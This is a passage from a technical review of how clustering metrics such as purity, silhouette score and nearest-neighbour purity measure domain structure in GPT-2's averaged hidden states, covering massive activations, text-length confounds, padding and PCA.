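A silhouette score doesn't require domain labels. It compares how close a text is to its own group and to the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the text's average distance to the other members of its group, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score for a clustering is the average of s over all texts. It is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart, about 0 when they touch, and negative when many texts are closer to another group than to their own.

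A high silhouette score shows that there are clear groups, but the groups may be unrelated to domain. With the four invented texts discussed earlier, k-means put one news text and one dialogue in each group. That split has a silhouette score of 0.99 but a purity of 0.5, the lowest value possible with two domains. Stanford NLP warns more generally that scores based only on similarity within and between clusters may not reflect how well a clustering works in an application.

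An experimenter can also compute the silhouette score using the domains as the groups. For the four invented texts, the score is about −0.5, which correctly indicates that the domains are not the main division. This needs no clustering algorithm, so the result doesn't depend on a threshold or a chosen number of groups. But it assumes that each domain's texts lie close together in a single region. If the scientific texts were physics papers in one region and medical papers in another, they could score badly even with no news or dialogue near them.

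### Nearest-neighbour purity

Nearest-neighbour purity, or kNN purity, requires no clustering and does not assume a single cloud. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, the October 2026 study of models that process images and text, defines it as the share of a vector's k nearest neighbours that have the same label as the vector, averaged over all vectors. If four of a vector's five nearest neighbours share its label, that vector's score is 0.8.

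The study measures straight-line distance between the full vectors, without PCA, and repeats the calculation for several values of k. Each vector represents one text token or one small image patch, so the scores describe individual tokens rather than averages over texts.

Its chance level is much simpler than that of cluster purity. With K equally large categories, a randomly chosen neighbour has the same label about 1/K of the time. This gives 0.33 for three categories and 0.08 for twelve, whatever the value of k. For 600 texts in three equal domains, the exact figure is 199/599, which is also the probability that two randomly chosen texts share a domain. The calculation doesn't involve splitting groups, so splitting can't raise the score.

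The study also keeps the vectors fixed and changes the labels. In the main comparison, each set of labels has 12 categories with equal numbers of samples, so all sets have the same chance level. Text tokens are labelled by source dataset or part of speech, and part of speech scores higher. Image patches are labelled by source dataset, average colour or position in the image. Source dataset scores highest by a wide margin, which makes it unlikely that colour or position explains the grouping. The shorter three-domain comparison mentioned earlier also includes a line for the chance level.

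Comparing a label's purity with chance shows whether the label is related to how the vectors are arranged, and comparing it with the purity of other labels shows how strong that relation is relative to theirs. Part of speech is a hard baseline for domain to beat for individual tokens, because two nouns may have similar vectors even if one comes from a medical question and the other from a legal one. Averaging over a text would remove much of the difference between parts of speech, so the result doesn't show that grammar would also outscore domain in Tathe's pooled vectors.

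KNN purity can be high even when a domain has no single location. If the scientific texts formed 20 small clusters scattered among the news and dialogue, their nearest neighbours would still mostly be scientific. With individual tokens, the neighbours may also come from the same passage, because the study's definition excludes only the token itself. Two tokens from one passage always share a dataset, so some of the measured purity could reflect similarity within passages rather than across a dataset.

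An experimenter could use the method on the 600 pooled texts to test text length directly as an explanation. They could divide the texts into three equal groups by length (short, medium and long), then compute kNN purity for length and for domain at every layer. Chance level would be 0.33 for both. If length scored as high as domain in the early layers and the two curves fell together, the fall would be hard to interpret as a loss of domain information.

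## How well did domains cluster in earlier purity studies?

Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) scored GPT-2's averaged hidden states by purity before Tathe did, but only for the last layer. In *Translation Transformers Rediscover Inherent Data Domains*, Del, Korotkova and Fishel (2021) computed purity at every layer of two other models. Both studies fixed the number of clusters in advance, so their scores are easier to interpret than those in *LACE*, where the number depended on a distance threshold.

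### Five domains at GPT-2's last layer

Aharoni and Goldberg wanted to select training data for machine translation without relying on domain labels. They took 2,000 distinct English sentences from each of their five corpora and averaged the last hidden states over each sentence's tokens. They ran the models with Hugging Face's library, so the GPT-2 vectors are probably state 12, which includes the final normalisation. One of their plots is labelled "gpt2", the library's name for GPT-2 small.

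They then fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes the vectors as k overlapping clouds, each with its own centre, size and shape. The fitting alternates between two steps: estimating how likely each sentence is to belong to each cloud, and adjusting the clouds to suit those estimates. Aharoni and Goldberg stopped when the clouds settled or after 150 rounds. They tried 5, 10 and 15 clusters, both on the full vectors and after using PCA to shorten them to 50 numbers. These are some of the purity scores, in percent:

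| Model | 5 clusters, PCA | 10, PCA | 15, PCA | 5 clusters, no PCA | 10, no PCA | 15, no PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.66 | 88.02 | 88.37 | 85.74 | 85.08 | 86.37 |
| GPT-2 | 70.30 | 84.76 | 82.56 | 37.82 | 39.02 | 41.45 |
| word2vec | 53.65 | 68.14 | 73.44 | 45.93 | 65.80 | 76.26 |

The column headings in the published version confirm that GPT-2's higher scores are the ones with PCA. This agrees with the authors' remark that PCA helped most for models like GPT-2, in which each token's only context is the text before it.

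Word2vec, an older method, gives each word one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in, so a text's average vector depends only on its vocabulary. With PCA, GPT-2 scores 9 to 17 points higher than word2vec. Without PCA, it scores lower at every number of clusters, by 35 points at 15 clusters. Whether GPT-2's last layer separates domains better than word2vec therefore depends on whether PCA is used. GPT-2's lead with PCA can't be attributed to context alone, because the two models were also trained differently. GPT-2's state 0 would be a closer comparison.

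Aharoni and Goldberg suggest that BERT does better than GPT-2 because each of its token vectors draws on the whole sentence. That may account for the 3-point gap at 10 clusters with PCA. It can't account for most of the 46-point gap without PCA, because the direction of context is the same with or without PCA. The full vectors contain all the information in the 50 PCA components, so the low scores come from how the clustering method handles GPT-2's vectors, not from missing information.

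Going from 5 to 10 clusters raised GPT-2's purity score by 14 points and BERT's by less than 1. Perhaps the five clusters had split one domain and merged two others, which the extra clusters then separated. GPT-2's score fell by 2 points at 15 clusters.

Random starting points also affected the scores for some models. Over five runs with five clusters and PCA, the reported spread was 6.13 for BERT-large but 0.05 for GPT-2. The scores without PCA have no reported spread.

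### A random baseline below the possible minimum

For comparison, Aharoni and Goldberg assigned sentences to clusters at random and reported purities of 15.08, 16.77 and 17.78 percent. But with five equally large domains, purity can't fall below 20 percent. A calculation for random assignment gives about 21.0, 21.6 and 21.9 percent for 5, 10 and 15 clusters. They must have computed the baseline differently from their stated definition.

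The BERT score doesn't seem to have this problem. In the published counts for one BERT-base clustering with five clusters, 8,751 of the 10,000 sentences are in the cluster dominated by their own domain. This gives a purity of 87.51 percent, close to the reported average of 87.66. The same counts give an adjusted Rand index of about 0.72, so the result doesn't depend on using purity as the measure.

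The choice of baseline matters more when scores are low. LDA, a topic model that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, reached 24.31 percent with five clusters. This is 9 points above the reported baseline but only 3 above the calculated one. GPT-2 without PCA is about 17 points above the calculated baseline, so even its poor clusters are somewhat related to domain.

### The sentences in the wrong group

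The BERT clustering misplaced 1,249 sentences. It did worst on medical sentences, placing 1,413 of 2,000 in the medical cluster, 340 in the software cluster, 165 in the legal cluster and 82 in the subtitle cluster. It placed only 82 subtitles outside their own cluster, although Aharoni and Goldberg call subtitles the least topical of the five domains.

The misplaced sentences averaged 11.62 tokens, compared with 20.5 for the whole collection. The authors attribute this to short sentences providing less information about their domain. The software cluster contained the most sentences from other domains, 597, and more than half of them included numbers. One medical example consists only of three percentages, and a person would also have trouble assigning it to a domain.

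Many of the other misplaced sentences, like the boar priest subtitle, fit the topic of the cluster they were put in. A subtitle about the International Criminal Court went to the legal cluster, a medical sentence about an updated CD-ROM went to the software cluster, and a hazard warning about lung damage from the software corpus went to the medical cluster. "Automatic Red-Eye Removal" also went to the medical cluster, presumably because of the word "eye", but this is a real mistake. Aharoni and Goldberg chose these examples and did not count how many errors were sensible, so the true error rate is unknown.

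### Purity at every layer of a translation model

Del and colleagues asked whether translation models separate domains without domain labels. Their model has a six-layer encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a six-layer decoder, which produces the translation. They trained it on four corpora: European Parliament speeches, European Union legal documents, European Medicines Agency documents, and film and television subtitles. They compared it with XLM-R, a language model that covers about 100 languages and, like BERT, uses context from both sides of each word.

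For the layer-by-layer comparison, they took 3,000 English sentences from each corpus, averaged the hidden states over tokens at each layer, and ran k-means with four clusters from ten random starts. They kept the run with the tightest clusters and computed its purity. This is close to what Tathe later did with GPT-2, except that here every layer had the same number of clusters.

The translation model's encoder layers scored well above XLM-R. Del and colleagues describe the advantage as about 3.5 times, but their table shows a ratio of 1.4 at the layers they selected (72.56 against 52.9 percent). The translation model was also trained on these four corpora, so its high scores don't indicate what to expect from GPT-2, which had no such training.

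A version saved after the first pass through the training data scored slightly higher than one saved after the sixtieth. Del and colleagues suggest that the model quickly learns which words are typical of each domain and later moves towards more abstract representations. Tathe explains the GPT-2 curve similarly, but in terms of layer depth rather than training time. The purity scores don't show whether either explanation is correct.

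### Sentences against documents

Del and colleagues then selected one layer from each model: layer 4 of the translation model and layer 8 of XLM-R, according to the table's caption (the main text gives layer 7). They fitted k-means to about 2 million training sentences and used the resulting centres to assign sentences from separate development and test sets. For documents, they averaged the sentence vectors, clustered the averages, and gave every sentence the cluster of its document. Purity, in percent, rose sharply:

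| Data | Translation model, sentences | Translation model, documents | XLM-R, sentences | XLM-R, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Estonian, development | 72.56 | 100.0 | 52.9 | 72.89 |
| English–Estonian, test | 70.7 | 99.1 | 50.07 | 70.14 |
| German–English, development | 70.02 | 97.58 | 49.2 | 91.74 |
| German–English, test | 72.28 | 99.78 | 48.6 | 95.23 |

They offer two explanations. Averaging may cancel superficial features of single sentences, such as length, and leave the topic. Or a domain's typical vocabulary may be missing from any one sentence but appear reliably over a whole document.

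Both explanations rely on the same arithmetic. Suppose two domains have centres 1 unit apart on a line, and sentences scatter around their domain's centre with a standard deviation of 1. A boundary halfway between the centres puts 69 percent of sentences on the correct side. If each text is instead an average of 25 independent sentences, the scatter shrinks to 0.2 and more than 99 percent of texts fall on the correct side, although the model and the distance between the domains are unchanged. Sentences from one document share names and subjects, so each added sentence would reduce the scatter less than in this example.

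The score of 100.0 is based on only 111 documents, though the English–Estonian development set has 13,113 sentences. Of those documents, 91 are legal and the other 20 are split among three domains, including 3 subtitle files. All sentences in a document receive the same cluster, so one misplaced subtitle file would lower the score by about 8 points.

Having so few documents also raises the chance level. Assuming that documents within each corpus are equally long, putting the 111 documents into four groups at random would give an average purity of roughly 43 percent, compared with about 28 percent for randomly grouped sentences. This increase is far too small to explain the translation model's improvement, but it makes XLM-R's rise from 52.9 to 72.89 less impressive.

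XLM-R's test result shows how much a few documents can matter. The medical test set has only 12 documents, but they contain 26 percent of all the test sentences. Most of that text went to a cluster whose training data was mainly parliamentary speeches. Del and colleagues had adapted a separate copy of the translation model to each cluster, so a copy adapted mainly to speeches translated it. The BLEU score for medical translations, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 47.8 before any adaptation to 39.2.

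### Text length and the number of clusters

At sentence level, both models produced a cluster of very short sentences, averaging about four tokens. Later work supports the idea that length alone can produce such a cluster. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 online comments to different lengths and averaged their last-layer vectors from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. After they subtracted the overall mean from every vector, the average cosine similarity between comments was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each had their own region of the space.

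A cluster of short sentences lowers purity more when the number of clusters equals the number of domains. In a hypothetical example, four domains are equally large and a fifth of the sentences in each are very short. If the short sentences form one of four clusters, the other three have to hold the longer sentences from all four domains, so two domains merge and purity is 65 percent. A fifth cluster would let the merged domains separate and raise purity to 85 percent, with no change in the vectors. A similar effect may explain the jump in GPT-2's score between 5 and 10 clusters.

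Fixing the number of clusters doesn't prevent this, but it makes layers and models easier to compare. When every layer has four clusters and the same texts, chance purity is nearly constant, so a difference in purity reflects how the texts are arranged.

Under a threshold, by contrast, text length can change the number of clusters. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove that averaging vectors drawn at random from a collection brings the results closer together, and more so as the averages include more vectors. For k vectors of length 1 with an average pairwise cosine distance of D, their proof gives

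squared length of the average = 1 − D × (k − 1)/k

If sentences are typically 0.4 apart in cosine distance, both within and between documents, the average of ten sentences has a squared length of 1 − 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.64. The cosine between two such averages is about 0.6/0.64, or 0.94, so their distance is about 0.06. With the threshold of 0.15 from *LACE*, two ten-sentence texts would therefore share a cluster, but two single sentences would not. K-means with a fixed number of clusters would be unaffected if all distances shrank by the same factor.

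This contraction is consistent with the high document scores in Del and colleagues' study. Averaging sentences from the whole collection brings them closer to the overall mean, but a document's sentences come from one domain, so averaging them brings them closer to that domain's mean. Documents from the same domain are therefore close together, while the domains stay apart.

Neither study offers a rule for choosing the number of clusters. Arumae, Sun and Bhatia (2020) made early use of Aharoni and Goldberg's method in *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training*. They clustered training text to pick a varied sample that would help a model retain general knowledge while it learned from biomedical papers. They tried 5 and 10 clusters and found no interpretable pattern in the model's later performance.

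### The choice of labels

Some of the impurity in Del and colleagues' sentence clusters comes from the labels. The clusters repeatedly mixed European Union legal documents with European Parliament speeches, two corpora from related institutions that discuss much of the same legislation. If the four corpora had included cookery books instead of the speeches, purity would probably have been higher for the same model. This is one reason not to compare XLM-R's score of about 50 percent directly with BERT's 88 percent in the earlier study, which also used a different clustering method and a different number of domains.

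In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) divided a large collection of web pages into 24 k-means clusters and labelled each page by topic, such as health, and by format, such as tutorial. Normalised mutual information with the clusters was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for format. With 576 clusters, the values changed by at most 0.03. Their embedding model, which produces one vector per document, is not GPT-2, but the result suggests a possible problem for Tathe's experiment, whose labels mix topic and format. If GPT-2's clusters also followed topic more than format, dialogues about science might be grouped with scientific texts and lower the purity, even if the hidden states distinguished dialogue from articles.

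Clusters can also follow a property that nobody labelled in advance. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, clustered solutions to mathematics problems by the strength of activations and gradients in each part of a model. In all 40 combinations of model and problem source, the clusters had a higher silhouette score than each of 200 random groupings with the same cluster sizes. This is weak evidence, because k-means forms compact groups and would beat random groupings even on data with no real divisions. Stronger evidence comes from two language models used as judges, which found a shared solution method in 77 to 82 percent of the clusters and in 6 to 11 percent of control groups. Such clusters would score poorly if measured by topic, even though the grouping is meaningful.

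Higher purity also does not necessarily make a clustering more useful. For English–Estonian translation, Del and colleagues adapted copies of their model to XLM-R's sentence clusters, whose purity was only about 50 percent. The average BLEU score was 36.48, nearly the same as the 36.53 from adapting to the true corpora, while random groups gave 35.28.

Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a much larger scale in *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*. They used k-means to cluster texts from the Pile, a training collection from many sources, and averaged purity over 50 million clusters. They also checked whether texts in the same cluster were similarly hard for a language model to predict. Gecko, a model built for search, had the third-highest purity of five methods but did poorly on this second test.

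The two methods with higher purity than Gecko both used a small language model that Sam and colleagues had trained on the same collection. One averaged the model's final hidden states, and the other averaged its input token vectors, which ignores context and word order. The second method still produced purer clusters than BERT. The sequences were 1,280 tokens long, so each average covered far more vocabulary than one of Aharoni and Goldberg's 20-token sentences.

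## What does averaging over tokens do in GPT-2's middle layers?

Mean pooling gives every token in a text the same weight, but in GPT-2's middle layers the first token's vector has a far larger norm than the others, so it can make up much of the average. Its contribution shrinks as texts get longer, so the averages of a short text and a long one can differ greatly even if both are about the same thing.

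### A few enormous numbers

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a "massive activation" as a number in a hidden state that is larger than 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. They found these activations in many language models, always in a few fixed coordinates. Massive activations occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B, but only at the first token in GPT-2. These activations appear in the early layers, stay almost constant through the middle ones and disappear in the last.

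In GPT-2 small, the largest massive activation is at coordinate 447 and reaches about 3,000. Later tokens typically have values about a hundred times smaller. Sun and colleagues mention that Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found values of up to 3,000 in GPT-2's penultimate layer, so the massive activation seems to last until state 11.

These massive activations barely depend on the text. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest in magnitude averaged −1,277.5 over 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 14.6. When Sun and colleagues replaced that model's massive activations with their averages, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) stayed at 4.88, but setting them to zero raised it to 5,729. The model's predictions therefore rely on the values being present, but hardly at all on how they vary between texts. GPT-2's architecture also limits how much the first token's vector can reflect the text,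 because it can't depend on any later token.

### Where the numbers come from

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the massive activations of GPT-2 small to the position vector that the model adds to the first token. The first block's feed-forward network turns this vector into one with extreme values at coordinates 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.

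Ran-Milo and colleagues build on earlier work that places the main jump in coordinate 447 in the feed-forward network of "layer 2". That count appears to start at 0, so this layer would be the third block and its output would be state 3. They found that later feed-forward networks process position much as the first does, though more weakly. The two accounts are compatible if the first block starts a signal that the third greatly enlarges.

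The large values attract attention weight. Each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens available to it. For tokens in the second half of a 40-token text, an average of 56 percent of this weight goes to the first token in blocks 4 to 11. When Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced the first position vector with the second, the share fell to under 2 percent. Setting the first word's own vector to zero left the share at 56 percent, so the effect comes from the token's position rather than the word itself.

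Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, attribute the heavy attention to the first token to the rule that a head's attention weights must add up to 1. A head that finds nothing relevant must still put its weight somewhere, and the first token is the only one that every later token can use. In the GPT-2 models they trained, the first token received 46 percent of attention under the standard formula and 4 percent under a modified one that lets the weights add up to less than 1.

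Unusually large activations remained, however, and Kaul and colleagues attribute these mainly to the training algorithm. Kurtosis, which measures how extreme the outliers are, is about 3 for a normal distribution. It was 140 in a GPT-2 model trained with the common Adam algorithm and about 3 in one trained with a simpler method. They also found that a GPT-2 model trained without position vectors still favoured its first token, though less strongly. The position vector thus leads the released GPT-2 to favour its first token, but other mechanisms can produce the same preference, as Ran-Milo and colleagues also conclude.

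The values also appear abruptly in newer models. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that a single layer creates them in each model they studied. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where the normalisation and feed-forward weights together amplify the first token's vector. After this layer, the vector points in nearly the same direction for every input and at every later layer they examined.

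### The first token's share of the average

For a text of T tokens, the pooled vector is

average = (1/T) × first token's vector + ((T − 1)/T) × average of the other tokens

If coordinate 447 of the first token is 3,000, the first term adds 3,000/T to that coordinate of the average. Many methods then centre the averages by subtracting the mean over all texts. The table shows this contribution before and after centring for a collection with equal numbers of texts at three lengths. The values are calculated from the formula, not measured.

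| Tokens in the text | First token's contribution to coordinate 447 | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 200 | +83 |
| 30 | 100 | −17 |
| 60 | 50 | −67 |

If every text had the same length, the contribution would be the same for all of them and centring would remove it. When lengths differ, centring removes only the part common to all texts, and the remainder depends only on length.

The remainder can easily outweigh all other differences between the averages. In the table, coordinate 447 has a standard deviation of about 62 across texts. If we assume a standard deviation of 1 for each of the other 767 coordinates, coordinate 447 would account for about 84 percent of the total variance, and the main difference between texts would be their length.

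The effect depends on 1/T, so it is strongest among short texts. The averaged activations of 15-token and 30-token texts differ by 100 at coordinate 447, but those of 500-token and 1,000-token texts differ by only 3.

How much this matters for *LACE* depends on the lengths of its 600 texts, which the paper doesn't report. Their three domains have the same names as the first three of ten synthetic families that Tathe used in other experiments, where each sequence is 32 characters long. If the 600 texts came from the same generator, each would have perhaps eight tokens, and the first token would add about 375 to the average in coordinate 447. The averages for texts of six and ten tokens would then differ by 200 in that coordinate. If the texts were full news articles and scientific papers instead, the first token would hardly affect the average.

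### When length passes for domain

Text length is a confounder if it differs between domains, because clusters that follow length will then appear to follow domain. Suppose each domain has 200 texts and the clusters depend only on coordinate 447. The result is determined by how the lengths are distributed:

- If dialogues have 15 tokens, news texts 30 and scientific texts 60, the clusters separate all three domains and purity is 1.
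- If dialogues have 15 tokens and the other two domains have 60, the dialogues separate, the other two merge and purity is 0.67.
- If half the texts in every domain have 15 tokens and half have 60, each cluster contains all three domains equally and purity is 0.33.

These clusterings use only the lengths of the texts. The massive activation could therefore lower or raise purity in the middle layers, depending on the collection. The second case gives a purity of 0.67, exactly what *LACE* reports for the middle layers, but many other groupings give the same score, so the match is weak evidence.

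Matching the lengths across domains would stop length from imitating domain. It would not stop length from hiding domain, as the third case shows.

Length affects averages in other models too, including ones in which no single token is known to dominate. In Liu and Shu's study, the averages for online comments were most alike when the comments were very short or very long. Gao and colleagues review earlier findings that the embeddings of longer texts vary less and are harder to tell apart. They argue that semantic shift, roughly how much the meaning changes within a text, predicts severe concentration of the embeddings better than length does, and that length is not the fundamental cause. Meaning usually changes more within a long text than a short one, so length and semantic shift are hard to separate in ordinary collections.

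The first-token effect is different because it would arise even between two texts with the same subject and meaning. Nobody seems to have measured how much it changes domain clusters in GPT-2.

### Could this cause a dip and a recovery?

The massive activation stays about the same size through the middle layers, but the other tokens' vectors grow. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, they become about 4.5 percent longer with each block over most of the network. One plausible reason is that every operation works on a normalised copy of the vector, without the vector's true length. A block therefore can't easily cancel what earlier blocks added, but it can outweigh it by adding something larger. In GPT-2 small, the growth speeds up with depth.

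This may explain the reported curve. In states 1 and 2, the first token's massive activation has not reached full size, so the averages mostly reflect the other tokens and the domains separate. In state 3 it reaches full size, and texts start to cluster by length. The other tokens' vectors then grow until differences between domains outweigh differences in length, and purity recovers. By state 12 the massive activation has gone. The dip in *LACE* begins at layer 3, which fits this explanation well if the paper's layers are states 1 to 12.

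This explanation is a hypothesis that nobody has tested on the 600 texts, and the recovery is the hardest part for it to account for. Texts of 40 and 60 tokens differ by 25 at coordinate 447 in every middle layer. If two domains were 20 apart in state 3 and this distance grew at GPT-2 XL's rate, it would reach 25 after five blocks, which matches the reported recovery at layer 8. But texts of 15 and 60 tokens differ by 150, so the distance between the domains would have to grow more than sevenfold. GPT-2 small's faster growth would help, but a recovery this early still requires the distance between domains to be fairly close to the difference due to length from the start.

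Measurements from other models give mixed support for a recovery at layer 8. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary tokens' vectors start to lengthen at about 40 to 60 percent of a model's depth. In a 12-block model this would be around blocks 5 to 7, which fits. However, the first token loses most of its dominance only in the last 15 percent, or after block 10. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports clearly smaller values in the Pythia models only in the first one to three layers and the last one or two. Layer 8 seems early compared with these last two findings.

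Earlier work found a U-shaped curve caused by one token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured entropy, meaning how evenly a text's token vectors spread over different directions. It fell sharply in the middle layers of six models and rose again near the end. In LLaMA3 8B it dropped to 0.02 bits, but it stayed at about 0.5 bits when they removed the first layer's feed-forward output for the first token only. They also proved that a long enough token vector lowers entropy by making one direction dominate.

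That experiment is only a partial precedent, because its entropy describes the tokens within one text, while purity compares averages across texts. A low-entropy layer could still produce averages that separate domains well, particularly if all the texts have the same length.

The same paper contains evidence against a general problem in middle layers. Across 32 embedding tasks, such as classification and clustering, performance usually peaked between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the layers, where massive activations are largest. The good results on clustering tasks can't be explained by a trained classifier learning to ignore one coordinate. At least, massive activations don't make middle layers useless for comparing texts, and a dip in GPT-2 would have to depend on details such as text length and how the clustering handles large coordinates.

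### The attention-mixing explanation

Tathe attributes the dip to attention mixing information across tokens, but measurements of attention don't fit this explanation well. From block 4 onwards, more than half of the attention weight in GPT-2 small goes to the first token, whose vector is nearly the same for every text. The vector that a head copies from the first token is also unusually small in these blocks, so a head that attends mostly to it adds little to the other tokens.

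Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret such attention as a way to turn mixing off. In their models, mixing is strongest in the early layers and drops sharply once the massive activations appear. It rises again in the late layers only in models that, like GPT-2, don't use rotary position encoding, a newer method of representing position. If GPT-2 follows this pattern, mixing is weakest in the middle layers, the opposite of what Tathe's explanation requires.

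This doesn't rule out the explanation, because nearly half of the attention weight in GPT-2's middle blocks still goes to other tokens, and the effects of earlier mixing stay in the running sum. Attention to the first token might also make texts look more alike. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that it adds almost the same vector to every token, whatever the text. If GPT-2 does this too, all the averages would shift in a common direction and the angles between them would shrink. Centring would remove most of that shift.

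The simplest way to compare the two explanations would be to leave the first token out of the average, because the length effect comes from that token and attention mixing affects the others. The predictions below follow from this reasoning.

| Change to the experiment | If the first token causes the dip | If attention mixing causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the first token out of the average | Dip shrinks or disappears | Dip stays |
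| Cut all texts to one length and centre the averages | Dip shrinks or disappears | Dip stays, unless shorter texts change it |
| Compare clusters with length labels | Middle layers match length best | No particular match with length |

If removing the first token only shrinks the dip, that would suggest that both are involved. Purity in the middle layers might instead fall, which would mean that the domains had different typical lengths and the massive activation had been helping to separate them.

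An experimenter could go further by training a GPT-2 model without massive activations. Sun and colleagues did this by giving each attention head an extra pair of learned vectors that it can direct unneeded attention to. Their model predicted text as well as a standard GPT-2 trained the same way. If a dip still appeared when such a model processed texts of mixed lengths, massive activations couldn't be the cause. The comparison would need a standard model trained on the same data, since the released GPT-2 differs in other ways.

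### Padding

GPT-2 has no padding token, so people usually pad short texts with its end-of-text token. Padding after the text can't affect the real tokens, so the average is correct as long as it excludes the padding.

If the program includes padding in the average and pads every text to 60 tokens, it always divides by 60, so the first token adds 50 to coordinate 447 of the average whether the text has 15 real tokens or 60. Centring would remove this contribution, but texts could still cluster by length because the shorter ones contain more padding.

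Many programs pad each batch only to the length of its longest text. If the longest text is 30 tokens in one batch and 60 in another, the first token adds 100 to every average in the first batch and 50 to every average in the second. If the experimenter also processes the texts one domain at a time, differences between batches could look like differences between domains.

Padding can also come before the text. A padding token then occupies the first position and, unless the program renumbers the positions, should receive the massive activation instead of the text's first word. Averages over the real tokens would then exclude that activation, except for the longest text in each batch, which has no padding. Clustering averages that include the activation together with averages that exclude it would be worse than using either kind consistently.

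### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to exclude position 0 from the average. A clustering of nearly 25 million single-token activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did the same, leaving out the first position of every document. With mean pooling, this loses one token's worth of information per text.

An experimenter has to run the model on the whole text and then discard the first vector, because deleting the first word beforehand would put the second word in first position, where it would acquire the massive activation. Adding an end-of-text token at the start and leaving it out of the average also works, and this keeps all the real words in the average.

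Another remedy is to cut every text to the same number of tokens. In their study of attention, Ran-Milo and colleagues cut film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code to exactly 40 tokens so that differences in length wouldn't distort the results. In an average over 40 tokens, coordinate 447 would receive 75 in every text. This remedy works only with centring, because otherwise a large shared component makes all the averages point in similar directions and the cosine distances become small. Cutting also discards the rest of each long text and excludes any text shorter than the limit.

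A third option keeps all the tokens but scales each vector to length 1 before averaging. The first token then has no more influence than any other. Scaling the average afterwards doesn't help, because the first token has already determined much of its direction. Scaling each token also removes the extra weight that the ordinary average gives to longer vectors, and some of those differences in length may be informative.

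The best option probably depends on the texts, but excluding position 0 changes the least. An experimenter could report the curve with and without position 0, and add the correlation between 1/T and the main direction of variation at each layer. If that correlation were strong in states 3 to 11 and vanished without the first token, it would show directly that the massive activation was responsible.

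Excluding the first token wouldn't remove every unusually large value. Kaul and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 blocks, certain coordinates are large at all token positions, though most extreme at the first, so their contribution to an average doesn't shrink as the text gets longer. Massive activations are also unlikely to explain why Aharoni and Goldberg's GPT-2 clusters were so poor without PCA, because the averages they clustered came from the last layer.

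### What any average leaves out

Even without the first token, pooling discards the differences among a text's tokens, so a text with tightly packed vectors and one with widely scattered vectors can have the same average. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often this happens with a score that runs from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − distance between the averages) × distance between the spreads

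The score is high when two texts have similar averages but different spreads, so pooling loses a real difference between them. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, it averaged 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base, a version of BERT trained further to produce text embeddings. In most models trained this way, pooling lost less than in the models they came from. Hara and colleagues attribute this to each text's tokens lying closer together.

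GPT-2 has had no training of this kind, so BERT is probably the better guide, but the score doesn't transfer directly to GPT-2's middle layers. It assumes that the total variance of a text's tokens is at most twice the squared length of their average. If the first token's vector is so long that the others hardly count, the ratio is

(1/T − 1/T²) / (1/T²) = T − 1

A text of four tokens would exceed the limit, and one of 30 tokens could have a ratio of up to 29. An experimenter would have to exclude the first token or normalise each vector before using the score on GPT-2. The score would then show whether texts from different domains have similar averages but different spreads in the middle layers. If they do, clustering the averages would miss a difference that the token vectors contain.

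## How do PCA and the clustering rule shape the curve?

Tathe averaged each text's token activations, used PCA to reduce each average from 768 numbers to 32, and then grouped the reduced vectors by angle. The results of both steps depend on how the vectors vary at a given layer, and this variation changes a lot with depth. The same settings can therefore produce different groups at different layers even if the domains are equally distinct at all of them.

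### What PCA keeps

PCA first centres the text vectors by subtracting their overall average from each one. It then finds the directions of greatest variance and projects each vector onto the first k, recording its position along each.

If two news texts are at (1, 2) and (5, 6) and two dialogues are at (2, 1) and (6, 5), their average is (3.5, 3.5). Subtracting it puts the news texts at (−2.5, −1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) and the dialogues at (−1.5, −2.5) and (2.5, 1.5). The variance is greatest along the diagonal where both numbers rise together. It is 8 there and 0.5 along the perpendicular diagonal, so the first direction holds 94 percent of the total. Projected onto that direction, the news texts are at −2.83 and 2.83, and so are the dialogues, so each news text coincides with a dialogue. The perpendicular diagonal holds only 6 percent of the variance but separates the domains perfectly.

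PCA picks the k directions that hold the most variance, whatever the source of that variance. For example, *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that for differences between the vectors of paired words in one layer of the language model Gemma 2, the first direction mainly reflected how much the words' last tokens differed in length.

### When 32 directions lose the domain, and when they help

The averages of three domains always lie in a plane, so two directions are enough to capture every difference between those averages. Whether PCA keeps those directions depends on how their variance compares with that of other directions. Two equally common domains whose averages are a distance d apart add d²/4 to the variance along the line between them.

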